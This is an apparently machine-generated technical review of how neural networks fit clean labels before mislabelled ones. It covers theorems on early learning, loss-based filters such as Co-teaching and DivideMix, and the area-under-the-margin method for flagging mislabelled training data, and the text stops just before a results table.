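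The proof relies on the fact that a small change to the weights affects the network's outputs almost identically for all inputs in the same cluster. Moving the weights in a few directions therefore shifts the outputs of a whole cluster together, and gradient descent makes fast progress along these directions. To change the output for one mislabelled bird without changing it for its neighbours, the weights have to move along directions that have little effect on any output, which takes many more steps.

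Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak checked whether real images have this structure. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles to measure how strongly the outputs of a network with about 270,000 weights responded in each direction. Only 10 to 20 directions had a response more than a tenth as strong as the largest, and the pattern was similar before and after training.

They also proved that if two inputs are within a distance ε of each other but have labels that differ by δ, a randomly initialised network must move its weights by at least an amount roughly proportional to δ/ε to fit both. A bird labelled "dog" is therefore harder to memorise if it looks very much like other birds than if it looks unusual. In an experiment on 3,000 handwritten digits, the weights moved further when more of the labels were wrong.

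Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that the theorem needs several clean examples at practically the same location as each mislabelled one, and that real datasets often lack them. A second objection is that the theorem describes lazy training, in which the weights stay near their starting values and the network mostly reuses the features it had at random initialisation. Networks in practice learn new features, so the proof might miss part of what happens.

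### A theorem with feature learning

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed a small convolutional network outside the lazy regime. The network applies the same filters to each part of its input, and each input has just two parts, or patches. One patch contains the class signal, +μ or −μ, and the other contains random noise ξ unrelated to the class. They write each filter's weights as the sum of its starting value, some amount of μ, and some amount of every training example's noise patch. The amount of μ measures how much the filter has learned about the class, and the amount of each noise patch measures how far it has memorised that example.

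Han and colleagues' two most important conditions are that the probability of a wrong label is below one half in each class, though it can differ between classes, and that n·SNR² stays between fixed bounds as the problem grows. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the length of μ divided by the typical length of ξ, so n·SNR² is the ratio n|μ|²/|ξ|² from the one-step calculation. The proof also requires this ratio to exceed a constant, which they don't specify. In the linear case, the one-step calculation puts this constant at 1/(1 − 2τ). The remaining conditions are that the number of dimensions is at least on the order of n² and that the initial weights and steps are small.

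Under these conditions, training has two stages. By the end of the first, the network has learned more of the signal than of any example's noise, so it fits every clean example and assigns every mislabelled one to its true class. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero and the network fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels by memorising the noise patches of those examples. The test error is close to zero if training stops after the first stage, but is eventually at least half the smaller flip rate if training continues.

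That last result depends on an unusual test set. Its inputs reuse the noise patches from the training examples, with some fresh noise added, to imitate misleading backgrounds that recur in new pictures. Memorised noise does harm here because the test inputs contain it too.

Han and colleagues ran the model with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped. The ratio n·SNR² was 20, far above the linear threshold of 1.25. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell to zero and then climbed, as the theorem predicts. They also trained VGG, a deep image classifier, on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, and estimated how much each pixel contributed to its predictions. At epochs 1 and 41, the predictions for mislabelled pictures relied on features such as wings and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, they relied on scattered details, including parts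 of the background. This roughly matches the verbal explanation of early learning, but the evidence comes from a few pictures and an attribution method that makes errors.

The theorem covers only random label flips. Han and colleagues leave open whether the two stages persist in deeper networks, or when the chance of a label error depends on the image.

### What the theorems establish about low loss

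Han and colleagues prove that the small-loss criterion separates clean examples from mislabelled ones at the end of the first stage, when every clean example has a loss of at most ln 2 and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least ln 2. With two classes, ln 2 is the loss at a margin of zero, so this means the network has fitted all of the clean labels and none of the wrong ones.

The guarantee applies at one moment in training, which cannot be calculated for real data. Han and colleagues suggest using the moment when validation accuracy peaks instead. The cut-off also applies only to two classes, because with more classes a correctly classified example can have a loss above it.

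Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, reach a related conclusion without considering the order of learning. They start from an ideal network, which has the lowest possible expected loss over the distribution of noisy data. Given a picture of a bird, this network outputs the probability that a bird receives each label, rather than memorising the label of that picture. Suppose 70% of dogs and 10% of birds are labelled "dog". The ideal network then has a loss of 0.36 on a dog labelled "dog" and 2.30 on a bird labelled "dog".

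Gui and colleagues prove that clean examples have a lower loss than mislabelled ones with the same assigned label if each diagonal entry of the noise transition matrix is larger than every other entry in its row and column. A real network still ranks two examples correctly if its probabilities differ from the ideal network's by less than half the difference between the relevant entries. For the dog and the bird, that limit is 0.3. The theorem does not cover comparisons between examples with different assigned labels.

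A real network moves far from this ideal as it memorises wrong labels, so the result is useful only because there is an early learning period when the network has learned the classes but not yet those labels.

### When the shared signal is weak or hidden

All the theorems on early learning assume that examples of a class share a signal that the network can learn from its first training steps, and that this signal is strong enough relative to the features specific to each example. If either condition fails, the network can fit incorrect labels before correct ones.

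Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, proved that this order reverses in one case. The positive class has two clusters, centred on μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative class has two, centred on μ₂ and −μ₂, at right angles to the first pair. The average input of each class is zero, so the effects of its two clusters on a linear classifier's weights cancel, and the classifier cannot separate the classes. After one gradient step, a two-layer network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does no better than guessing on new examples. Over later steps, its hidden units turn towards the cluster centres, and test accuracy approaches 100% while the network continues to fit the wrong labels. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

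The cancelling averages are only part of the cause. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier study of the same kind of data, with cluster centres further from the origin, found the usual order. With early stopping, the network in that study classified new examples perfectly and had not fitted the wrong labels. In Xu and colleagues' own setting, the signal is extremely weak, because their assumptions make n|μ|²/|ξ|² less than 1/n, whereas the one-step condition for early learning requires it to be above 1. With a signal this weak, a linear classifier would memorise immediately even if the averages did not cancel.

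*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) contains a similar result, though for a different purpose. It analyses a method that injects random label errors during training on data with a weak signal. By the end of the first phase, memorised noise dominates the network's output. The signal catches up later because the changing labels stop the memorised part from growing.

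In the one-step example, the model memorised the small dataset immediately, but clean examples still ranked above mislabelled ones. That ranking would be less likely to survive here. The gap between clean and mislabelled margins comes entirely from the shared direction, so where that direction cancels, a filter has almost no gap to measure after the first step.

### The reversed order in modular arithmetic

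These exceptions come from data built for a proof. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, published by Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu in May 2026, reports one from ordinary training runs. The task is mostly addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Liu and Lu trained a two-layer network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. Every training step used the full training set.

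At the start of training, the network's accuracy rose sooner on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared with four training algorithms and in both narrow and wide networks, and it was larger at lower noise rates.

Liu and Lu explain this through gradients. Let g_c and g_n be the summed gradients of the clean and the mislabelled examples, and N_c and N_n the numbers of each. A small step lowers the average loss of the two groups in proportion to

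s_c = (|g_c|² + g_c·g_n)/N_c and s_n = (|g_n|² + g_c·g_n)/N_n

They found that g_c·g_n was negative at the start, so the two groups partly worked against each other. Both s_c and s_n were still positive, and s_n was larger. They attribute the larger s_n to the small size of the mislabelled group, which they say gives each of its members a stronger push.

Group size cannot be the whole explanation. The negative term g_c·g_n appears in both formulas, and dividing it by the smaller N_n makes it lower the score of the mislabelled examples more. s_n can therefore be the larger score only if |g_n|²/N_n exceeds |g_c|²/N_c. Individual gradients start out at about the same size, so mislabelled examples would have to reinforce one another more, or hinder one another less, than clean examples do. In the model with birds and dogs the opposite is true, because the clean examples are the larger group and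 share μ.

Modular addition lacks a μ of this kind. Each number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that 3 is close to 4. The sums 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer but no input in common. Two different correct sums that share a number in the same position, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 9, always have different answers.

This breaks the assumptions of the theorems. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak need tight clusters with one class each, but here the sums with the same answer are the furthest apart. Each sum would have to be its own cluster, so a mislabelled sum would make its cluster 100% wrong. The models of Liu, Razavian and colleagues and of Han and colleagues assume a class signal in every input. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume exactly opposed gradients, which would make the loss on wrong labels rise at first, but Liu and Lu measured it falling. All four theorems describe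 full-batch gradient descent, so training on the full dataset does not break their assumptions. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken with small mini-batches, where the push towards a particular wrong answer is less consistent from step to step.

The missing signal explains why correct answers have no advantage, but not why wrong ones are fitted first. Correct sums may hinder each other's fitting, though this is an inference from the task and not something Liu and Lu measured. In an untrained network, fitting one example helps fit another with overlapping inputs if they have the same label, and slightly hinders it if they do not, because it lowers the output for the other's label. Correct sums that share a number always have different answers, so they always hinder each other. A wrong answer is random and occasionally matches that of an overlapping sum, and on average this occasional help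 roughly cancels the hindrance. The advantage of wrong answers would be greatest at low noise rates, where most of the overlapping sums are correct. That agrees with the reported pattern, but other explanations might too, and the question is unresolved.

The networks do learn the rule eventually. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a network can memorise wrong answers in modular arithmetic and still answer every new problem correctly. Liu and Lu found that the rule takes the form of periodic patterns in the weights. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, networks trained with 80% wrong answers became almost perfect on new problems. As in the XOR data, the examples have a lot in common, but the network must build new features before it can use what they share. The models in *Reason to Rote* did fit correct labels first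 on ordinary sums, so arithmetic alone is not the obstacle. They may have done so because the last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their sum.

Liu and Lu also report a reversal on MNIST, where images of the same digit resemble each other. They trained a three-layer network using the full dataset at each step, so each epoch is a single step.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels | Wrong-label accuracy expected by chance |
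|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% | 5.8% |

The last column is not from the paper and assumes that the network has learned nothing about the individual wrong labels. If the network classifies 2.86% of digits correctly, it gives an incorrect answer for the other 97.14%. Randomly drawn wrong labels would match one in nine of those answers, or 10.8% of all digits. The reported figures are all close to those calculated this way. After one step, the network did worse than guessing on the true classes, which alone would make its accuracy on the wrong labels look higher. The MNIST results are therefore weak evidence that the network fitted any wrong labels early. By the second step, its accuracy was far higher on the correct labels, which matches the order that Baygorrea and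 Gomes measured on the same digits.

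## How does a low training loss become a test for correct labels?

If a network fits clean examples first, most of the examples with a low loss partway through training should be clean. The small-loss criterion turns this expectation into a procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data for a few epochs, a stage called the warm-up.
2. Compute each example's loss on its assigned label.
3. Rank the examples by loss.
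4. Keep the share with the lowest losses and continue training on those alone.

Most methods repeat steps 2 to 4 during training, so an example they reject in one round can return in a later one. The procedure never uses the true labels, but someone has to decide when to measure the loss and how many examples to keep.

### When to measure the loss

All examples have about the same loss before training and again after the model has memorised them, so ranking them by loss at either point is little help in telling correct labels from wrong ones. The warm-up has to end somewhere between those two points.

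Li and colleagues used a warm-up of 10 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used 30 epochs of ordinary training, but 105 with mixup, which slows memorisation by blending pairs of pictures and their labels. Large training steps also helped delay memorisation. On Clothing1M, a pre-trained network fitted wrong labels within a single epoch, which Arazo and colleagues attributed to the small training steps and the patterned errors in that dataset. A warm-up that suits one network and dataset may therefore be far too long for another.

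### How many examples to keep

Suppose 400 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the ranking is perfect. Keeping 700 examples would let in 100 mislabelled ones, and keeping 500 would throw away 100 clean ones. Dropping a share equal to the noise rate avoids both errors. Real rankings contain mistakes, however, and dropping more can help. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) varied the share dropped on MNIST, using a two-network method explained below. The table gives test accuracy.

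| Noise | Drop 0.5 × noise rate | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| Pair-flip, 45% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Dropping 1.25 times the noise rate gave higher accuracy than dropping exactly the noise rate in all three cases. Dropping 1.5 times the rate made accuracy fall sharply under heavy noise. Han, Yao and colleagues suggest that too few examples remained, but at 50% noise the network still had 15,000 digits, which is normally plenty for MNIST. The two low scores are close to 80% and 70%, about what a network would get if the selection had removed two or three of the ten digits altogether. That is a guess from the numbers, but a filter that ranks all classes together could easily remove whole classes.

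Outside experiments, nobody knows the noise rate exactly. For WebVision, Li and Zhu give about 20% and *ChronoSelect* about 30%. Gui and colleagues mention estimating the rate by checking a random sample by hand. If 20% of labels are wrong, a sample of 400 would give the rate to within about four percentage points. Gui and colleagues also keep slightly fewer examples than the estimate implies. When the noise rate η is at most one half, they keep a share of 1 − 1.2η, which for WebVision at 20% noise is 76% instead of 80%.

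Many methods rank examples by loss within each mini-batch, because training computes those losses anyway. With a 40% noise rate and batches of 128, the filter would keep the 77 examples with the lowest losses. But the number of mislabelled examples in a batch will usually vary by chance from about 40 to 62. In a batch with 62, only 66 examples are clean, so at least 11 of the 77 kept are mislabelled. Ranking the whole dataset avoids this, but *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) notes that doing so sends every example through the network at least twice per epoch.

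### Co-teaching: two networks that select for each other

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If the bird labelled "dog" happens to have a low loss in one round, the network trains on it. This lowers the example's loss further and makes the network more likely to select it again.

Co-teaching trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. On every mini-batch, each network computes the loss for all examples and selects those with the lowest loss. Each network then trains on the other's selection. If network A selects a mislabeled example, network B trains on it, but A does so only if B selected it too.

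The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate, which the method takes as known. With 45% noise, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch in epoch 5 and 55% from epoch 10 onwards. The gradual start replaces a separate warm-up.

Han, Yao and colleagues compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and with a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects small-loss examples for itself. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

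| Noise | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Pair-flip, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

With symmetric noise, most of the gain comes from selection, and the second network adds two or three points. With pair-flip noise, the second network adds more than selection does. Neither helped much on CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise, where Co-teaching reached 34.8% and ordinary training reached 32.0%.

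Li and colleagues later tested how much a second network helps in their method, DivideMix. They used only one network's predictions at test time to keep the comparison fair. Training with a second network added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 at nominal noise rates of 20% and 50%, and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 at 90%. This suggests that the exchange between networks helps mainly when the filter makes many mistakes.

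### Turning a loss into a probability

Co-teaching needs the noise rate in advance. A mixture model estimates it from the losses. Partway through training, a chart of all the losses often has two humps, a low one made up mostly of clean examples and a higher one made up mostly of mislabelled ones. The model fits a curve to each hump and assumes that the lower hump is the clean one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an example with loss ℓ is clean:

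P(clean | ℓ) = λ_c p_c(ℓ) / [λ_c p_c(ℓ) + λ_m p_m(ℓ)]

Here p_c and p_m are the heights of the clean and mislabelled curves at ℓ, and λ_c and λ_m are the shares of examples in each group.

As an invented example, rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1 and suppose that both curves are Gaussian. The clean one has mean 0.1, variance 0.01 and weight 0.6. The mislabelled one has mean 0.6, variance 0.04 and weight 0.4. At a loss of 0.3, the clean curve has height 0.540 and the mislabelled one 0.648, so

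P(clean | 0.3) = 0.6 × 0.540 / (0.6 × 0.540 + 0.4 × 0.648) = 0.324 / 0.583 = 0.56

| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being clean | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The probability that a label is correct falls to one half at a loss of 0.308. If the curves were exactly right, a filter with that cut-off would discard about 11 of 600 clean examples and keep about 29 of 400 mislabelled ones, so 95% of the kept examples would be clean. The probability also depends on the mixture weights, which are the proportions of clean and mislabelled examples. If 80% of the examples were mislabelled, a loss of 0.3 would give a probability of only 0.17.

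Expectation-maximisation, the usual algorithm for fitting the curves, alternates between two steps. It uses the current curves to compute the probability that each example belongs to each group, then refits each curve to all the losses, weighted by those probabilities. Arazo and colleagues repeat both steps ten times after every epoch. The algorithm doesn't need any examples whose labels are known to be correct.

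In the invented example, the clean Gaussian puts about 16% of its area below zero, although losses can't be negative. Real clean losses cluster near zero, so Arazo and colleagues used beta distributions, which can be skewed and stay between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels replaced at random, the beta model ranked a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the Gaussian model. Test accuracy was 86.6% with the beta model and 83.5% with the Gaussian. However, Li and colleagues found that the beta model failed under asymmetric noise and went back to Gaussians.

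Arazo and colleagues kept suspicious examples but trained on a weighted average of the assigned label and the network's own prediction, giving the prediction more weight when the label was probably wrong. They also used mixup. Ordinary training ended at 26.3% accuracy in the 80% setting. When they replaced the estimated probabilities with one fixed weight for all examples, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.6%, so the mixture model contributed about 12 points.

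The random labels could match the true ones, so only 72% were actually wrong. When 80% were wrong, the same method scored 46.3%, though a modified version reached 74.1%. A mixture model can also do harm when there is little noise, because the losses then have no second peak. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the method ended at 66.2%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training.

### DivideMix: keeping the picture and dropping the label

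The image in a rejected example is still usable, so DivideMix (Li et al., 2020) discards only the label. It then uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together.

At the start of every epoch after the warm-up, each of two networks fits a two-Gaussian mixture to its losses. Examples whose labels have at least a 0.5 probability of being clean form the labelled set, and the rest form the unlabelled set. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division.

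For an example in the labelled set with clean probability w, the new training target is

w × assigned label + (1 − w) × network's prediction

Suppose the bird labelled "dog" has w = 0.56, and the network gives it a probability of 0.90 for bird and 0.05 each for dog and cat. The target is then 0.58 dog, 0.40 bird and 0.02 cat. DivideMix sharpens this by squaring the values and rescaling them to add up to one, which gives 0.68 dog and 0.32 bird. An example that passes the 0.5 cut-off keeps at least half of its target on the assigned label, so this step reduces the effect of the filter's mistakes but doesn't reverse them. If w were 0.3, DivideMix would ignore the label and use the average prediction of both networks, probably "bird". Finally, DivideMix blends pairs of pictures and their targets from the two sets, as mixup does.

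Under asymmetric noise, most losses were already near zero after the warm-up, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for confident predictions. This spread the losses out enough for the mixture model to work. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix ended at 92.1% accuracy, against 72.3% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, which contains real labeling errors, the gain was smaller, from 69.2% to 74.8%.

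These accuracies are weak evidence about the filter alone, since DivideMix adds so much to it. In a cleaner comparison, Gui and colleagues selected examples by loss, then trained either on the selection alone or on the same selection plus the rejected pictures without their labels. With 70% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, adding the rejected pictures raised accuracy from 82.2% to 91.5%, although the second version also gave less weight to selected examples with higher losses. With 10% noise, the gain was under one percentage point.

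The clean probability can also be much too high when the labeling errors come from people. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) examined examples with high clean probabilities in CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels. The network's suggested label matched the human label for 99.7% of these examples but was correct for only 74.7%. So about a quarter of the human labels in this group must have been wrong, compared with 40.2% in the whole dataset.

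### Why the average loss is more reliable

The loss on a single example fluctuates between epochs because each mini-batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction. Suppose a mislabelled example's loss is on average 1.0 higher than a clean one's, and both fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1.0. In a single epoch, the mislabelled example would have the lower loss 24% of the time. With losses averaged over ten epochs, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Real fluctuations are partly correlated between epochs, so averaging helps less than this in practice. The area under the margin also averages over epochs, but uses the margin instead of the loss.

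Gui and colleagues ranked examples by their mean loss over all of training, comparing only those with the same assigned label. Their theory covers only such comparisons, and comparing losses across classes can mislead. Suppose 40% of birds are labelled "airplane", while only 35% of cats keep their correct label, with the rest spread thinly over many classes. A network that had learned these proportions exactly would have a lower loss on a bird labelled "airplane" (0.92) than on a correctly labelled cat (1.05).

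The table shows the share of selected examples that were clean when every method kept the same number of examples. The second column shows the share that random selection would achieve, calculated from the noise settings. "Structured" noise is the asymmetric pattern that Patrini and colleagues introduced.

| Dataset and noise | Random selection | Co-teaching | Mean loss | Mean loss, class by class |
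|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 55% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 90% | 19% | 32.7% | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 40% | 60% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, structured 40% | 80% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | 21% | 33.4% | 65.1% | 66.1% |

Averaging helped most where the noise was heaviest. Ranking class by class made a clear difference only for structured noise, where some classes have many errors and others none. The table doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because Co-teaching also differs from the mean-loss method in that its networks train only on the examples they select.

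The theory requires each diagonal entry of the transition matrix to be the largest in its row and column. Uniform noise meets this requirement as long as some labels keep their original value. Pair-flip noise violates it once half the labels are wrong. When Gui and colleagues raised pair-flip noise to 50% and 60%, many mislabelled examples had lower mean losses than clean ones.

Averaging over too many epochs can also make results worse, as it did in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 80% noise, where the network was mostly memorising in the later epochs. Gui and colleagues averaged over 200 epochs and still got good results at moderate noise rates, perhaps because their large early training steps delayed memorisation. The best averaging window probably depends on how fast the network memorises.

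### Using the whole course of the loss

An average discards the order of the losses, and a single cut-off divides the examples into only two groups. Recent methods try to address both problems. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits three Gaussians, rather than two, to the average losses, and the middle one represents examples that are difficult to learn. *LiNC* (2026) also fits three Gaussians, but to a trust score that it learns for each example. When LiNC used only two groups, it changed many correct labels.

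*Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) describes other methods, which use timing. One counts the epochs until the network consistently classifies an example according to its label, and another feeds the training record to a second network trained to spot errors.

*ChronoSelect* compresses the record into four running averages of the network's predictions for each example, ordered from oldest to most recent. In epoch t, the most recent average takes 4/(t + 1) of its value from the new prediction, which is 40% in epoch 9 but only 4% in epoch 99. The older averages update more slowly, each from the next more recent one. The method keeps these records for two branches, which receive differently altered copies of each picture, and computes the loss on the assigned label from every average. It then sorts the examples into three groups:

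- **Clean:** the loss falls at every step from the oldest average to the most recent in both branches, and the branches always predict the same class.
- **Boundary:** the loss falls in the same way, but the branches sometimes disagree. Training uses a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels.
- **Noisy:** the loss does not fall at every step. Training ignores the label and only pushes the branches to agree.

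This removes the need for a noise rate or a loss cut-off, but the loss also falls from one epoch to the next when a network memorises a wrong label, such as "dog" for the bird. The rule has to reject the bird before that happens, so it still depends on early learning. The paper gives a theorem that errors in the predictions have a vanishing effect on the stored averages, but this cannot hold for persistent errors, because if every prediction is off by the same amount, every average is too.

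On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, *ChronoSelect* reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for DivideMix and 95.9% for DISC, a method from 2023. Its lead over DivideMix was larger on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, at 76.3% to 55.6%, but DivideMix was slightly ahead with 80% symmetric noise. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, most of the improvement came from selecting the clean group, which raised accuracy from 68.0% when training on everything to 92.5%. Adding the noisy group without its labels raised it to 93.3%, and adding the boundary group, whose examples a two-way filter would have had to accept or reject outright, raised it to 96.1%.

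## How does the area under the margin find mislabelled examples?

The area under the margin (AUM) is an example's average margin over training. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced it in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, along with a way to choose the cut-off without knowing the noise rate or needing any labels known to be correct.

### From the margin to the AUM

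In epoch t, an example x with assigned label y has the margin

M_t(x, y) = z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k

where z_k is the logit of class k in that epoch. The AUM is the mean of the margins over T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t M_t(x, y)

The AUM gets its name from a chart of the logits over time, where it is the area between the curve for the assigned class and the curve for the highest logit among the other classes, divided by the number of epochs. The area counts as negative wherever the assigned class has the lower logit. For the bird labelled "dog", the correctly labelled birds keep raising its "bird" logit, so its margin is negative for most of training. A dog of an unusual breed may also start with a negative margin, but the other dogs help to raise it.

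The margin can distinguish between examples that have the same loss. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one picture labelled "dog" a probability of 0.10 for dog and 0.90 for bird, and gives another picture a probability of 0.10 for every class. Both have a loss of 2.30. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the first picture has a margin of −2.20 and the second a margin of 0. The first margin is lower because the network predicts a specific class other than the label, rather than spreading its probability evenly.

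A disadvantage is that margins keep growing after the loss has almost reached zero. If a network firmly memorises a wrong label, the large positive margins from later epochs offset the negative ones from earlier epochs, so the result depends on when the averaging stops.

### An example over five epochs

The margins in this table are invented, as is the cut-off of −0.9.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AUM |
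|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hard, clean | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | −1.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

Only the mislabelled example has an AUM below the cut-off. At epoch 1, it has the same margin as the hard clean example, so no filter could tell them apart from that epoch's margins. By epoch 5, the network predicts the assigned label for all three examples, and the two lowest margins differ by only 0.5. Most of the useful evidence comes from epochs 2 to 4.

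Suppose training continues for five more epochs and both the hard example and the mislabelled one have a margin of 3.0 in each of them. Their AUMs rise to 1.5 and 0.6. The mislabelled example still ranks lower, but the gap has halved from 1.8 to 0.9, and the mislabelled example is now far above the old cut-off.

### Why one epoch is not enough

Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 picture during training with 40% label noise. The two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

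The paper's supplement has broader evidence than these two pictures. Pleiss and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures with six networks of different depths and designs, again with 40% noise. Between any two networks, the rankings by AUM had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for rankings by the margin without averaging. The correlations for training loss were almost identical to those for the unaveraged margin, which suggests that the stability comes from averaging rather than from using the margin instead of the loss. A mean loss might have been just as stable, but the comparison did not include one. Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because all six could give a low AUM to the same hard but correctly labelled pictures.

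### Setting the cut-off with threshold samples

How well an AUM cut-off of zero would work depends on the dataset. Zero is a natural choice because a negative margin means that the network would have predicted another class. It would work fairly well on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, where AUMs ranged from about −4 to 2 and most of the negative ones belonged to mislabelled pictures. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise rate, AUMs ranged from about −7 to 5, and a cut-off of zero would wrongly flag up to 40% of the clean pictures.

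Pleiss and colleagues mislabel some examples on purpose to find a cut-off that suits the dataset. They pick N/(c + 1) of the N training examples at random, where c is the number of classes, and assign these "threshold samples" to a made-up class, number c + 1, for which the network gets an extra output. No picture belongs to the made-up class, so every one of these labels is certainly wrong. Random labels from the real classes would accidentally correct some existing errors.

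Of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 45,000/11, or about 4,091, are threshold samples. That leaves about 40,909 pictures for the ten real classes, or about 4,091 each, so the made-up class is as common as the average real one.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that the made-up class has no genuine members, which biases its logit. A rough calculation shows why the threshold samples can still be useful. Suppose the 45,000 pictures include 4,500 birds, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. About 409 birds become threshold samples. Suppose the network has learned how often birds carry each label, but nothing about individual pictures. Each margin is then the logarithm of the ratio between two of the counts in the table.

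| Noise rate | Birds labelled "bird" | Birds in the made-up class | Birds with each wrong label | Clean margin | Threshold margin | Mislabelled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,273 | 409 | 91 | +2.08 | −2.08 | −3.58 |
| 40% | 2,455 | 409 | 182 | +1.79 | −1.79 | −2.60 |
| 80% | 818 | 409 | 364 | +0.69 | −0.69 | −0.81 |

At each of these noise rates, the threshold samples fall between the clean and the mislabelled birds, which is where a cut-off should be. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, this order holds as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, which for ten classes means a noise rate below 90%. The order can fail when one wrong label is much more common than the others. The task also gets harder as noise increases, with the distance between the clean and threshold margins in the table shrinking from 4.2 to 1.4.

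The AUMs of real pictures vary around such values. Pleiss and colleagues therefore use the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs as the cut-off, so only about 41 of the 4,091 are above it. If the AUMs of the real mislabelled examples had the same distribution, the filter would catch 99% of them. The percentile is in effect a target for recall. It doesn't limit how many clean examples the filter flags, because hard clean examples can also have AUMs below the cut-off.

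The exact percentile matters little. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Pleiss and colleagues got a test error of about 39% with the 99th percentile and 41% with the 90th. With the original labels, the choice made almost no difference.

### The full procedure

1. Pick N/(c + 1) training examples at random and relabel them as class c + 1.
2. Train a network on all N examples and record every example's margin in each epoch. Stop before the first drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.
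3. Average each example's margins to get its AUM.
4. Take the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs as the cut-off.
5. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below the cut-off.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with different threshold samples, to judge the examples that served as threshold samples the first time.
7. Remove the flagged examples and train a new network on the rest.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues normally trained for 300 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 150 and 225. At the lower learning rate, a network converges and memorises the examples it has not yet fitted, so they computed AUMs from the first 150 epochs only. They also reduced the mini-batch size from 256 to 64 for these runs because they found that the extra randomness in the steps reduced memorisation.

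Two runs of 150 epochs together take about as much computation as one ordinary run, and the final network must then be trained as well. The method only requires adding the extra output and recording the logits. It doesn't otherwise change the network or the loss function.

### Results with symmetric noise

Pleiss and colleagues added symmetric noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removed the examples that AUM flagged, and trained a 32-layer network on the rest. The table gives test error, averaged over four runs. The last column gives the error of a network trained on only the clean examples.

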